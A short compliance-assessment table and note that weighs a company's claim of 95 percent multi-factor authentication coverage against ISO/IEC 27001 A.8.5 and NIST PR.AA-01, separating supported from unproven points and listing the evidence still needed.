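| The sources support | Multi-factor authentication can help an organisation meet A.8.5, and managing credentials (PR.AA-01) helps make authentication reliable. |
| The sources do not prove | That multi-factor authentication is enough for either entry, or that 90 percent coverage is sufficient. |
| The company's evidence does not prove | That the 95 percent figure is true, whether it counts people, accounts or systems, or that the company withdraws credentials when staff leave. |
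| Suggested wording | "Multi-factor authentication contributes to ISO/IEC 27001:2022, A.8.5. The company reports 95 percent coverage, which we have not verified." |

To fill the remaining gaps, an assessor would need the login settings, a list of accounts without multi-factor authentication, and records of revoked credentials. If the uncovered 5 percent includes the system administrators, the company may still have a serious weakness.
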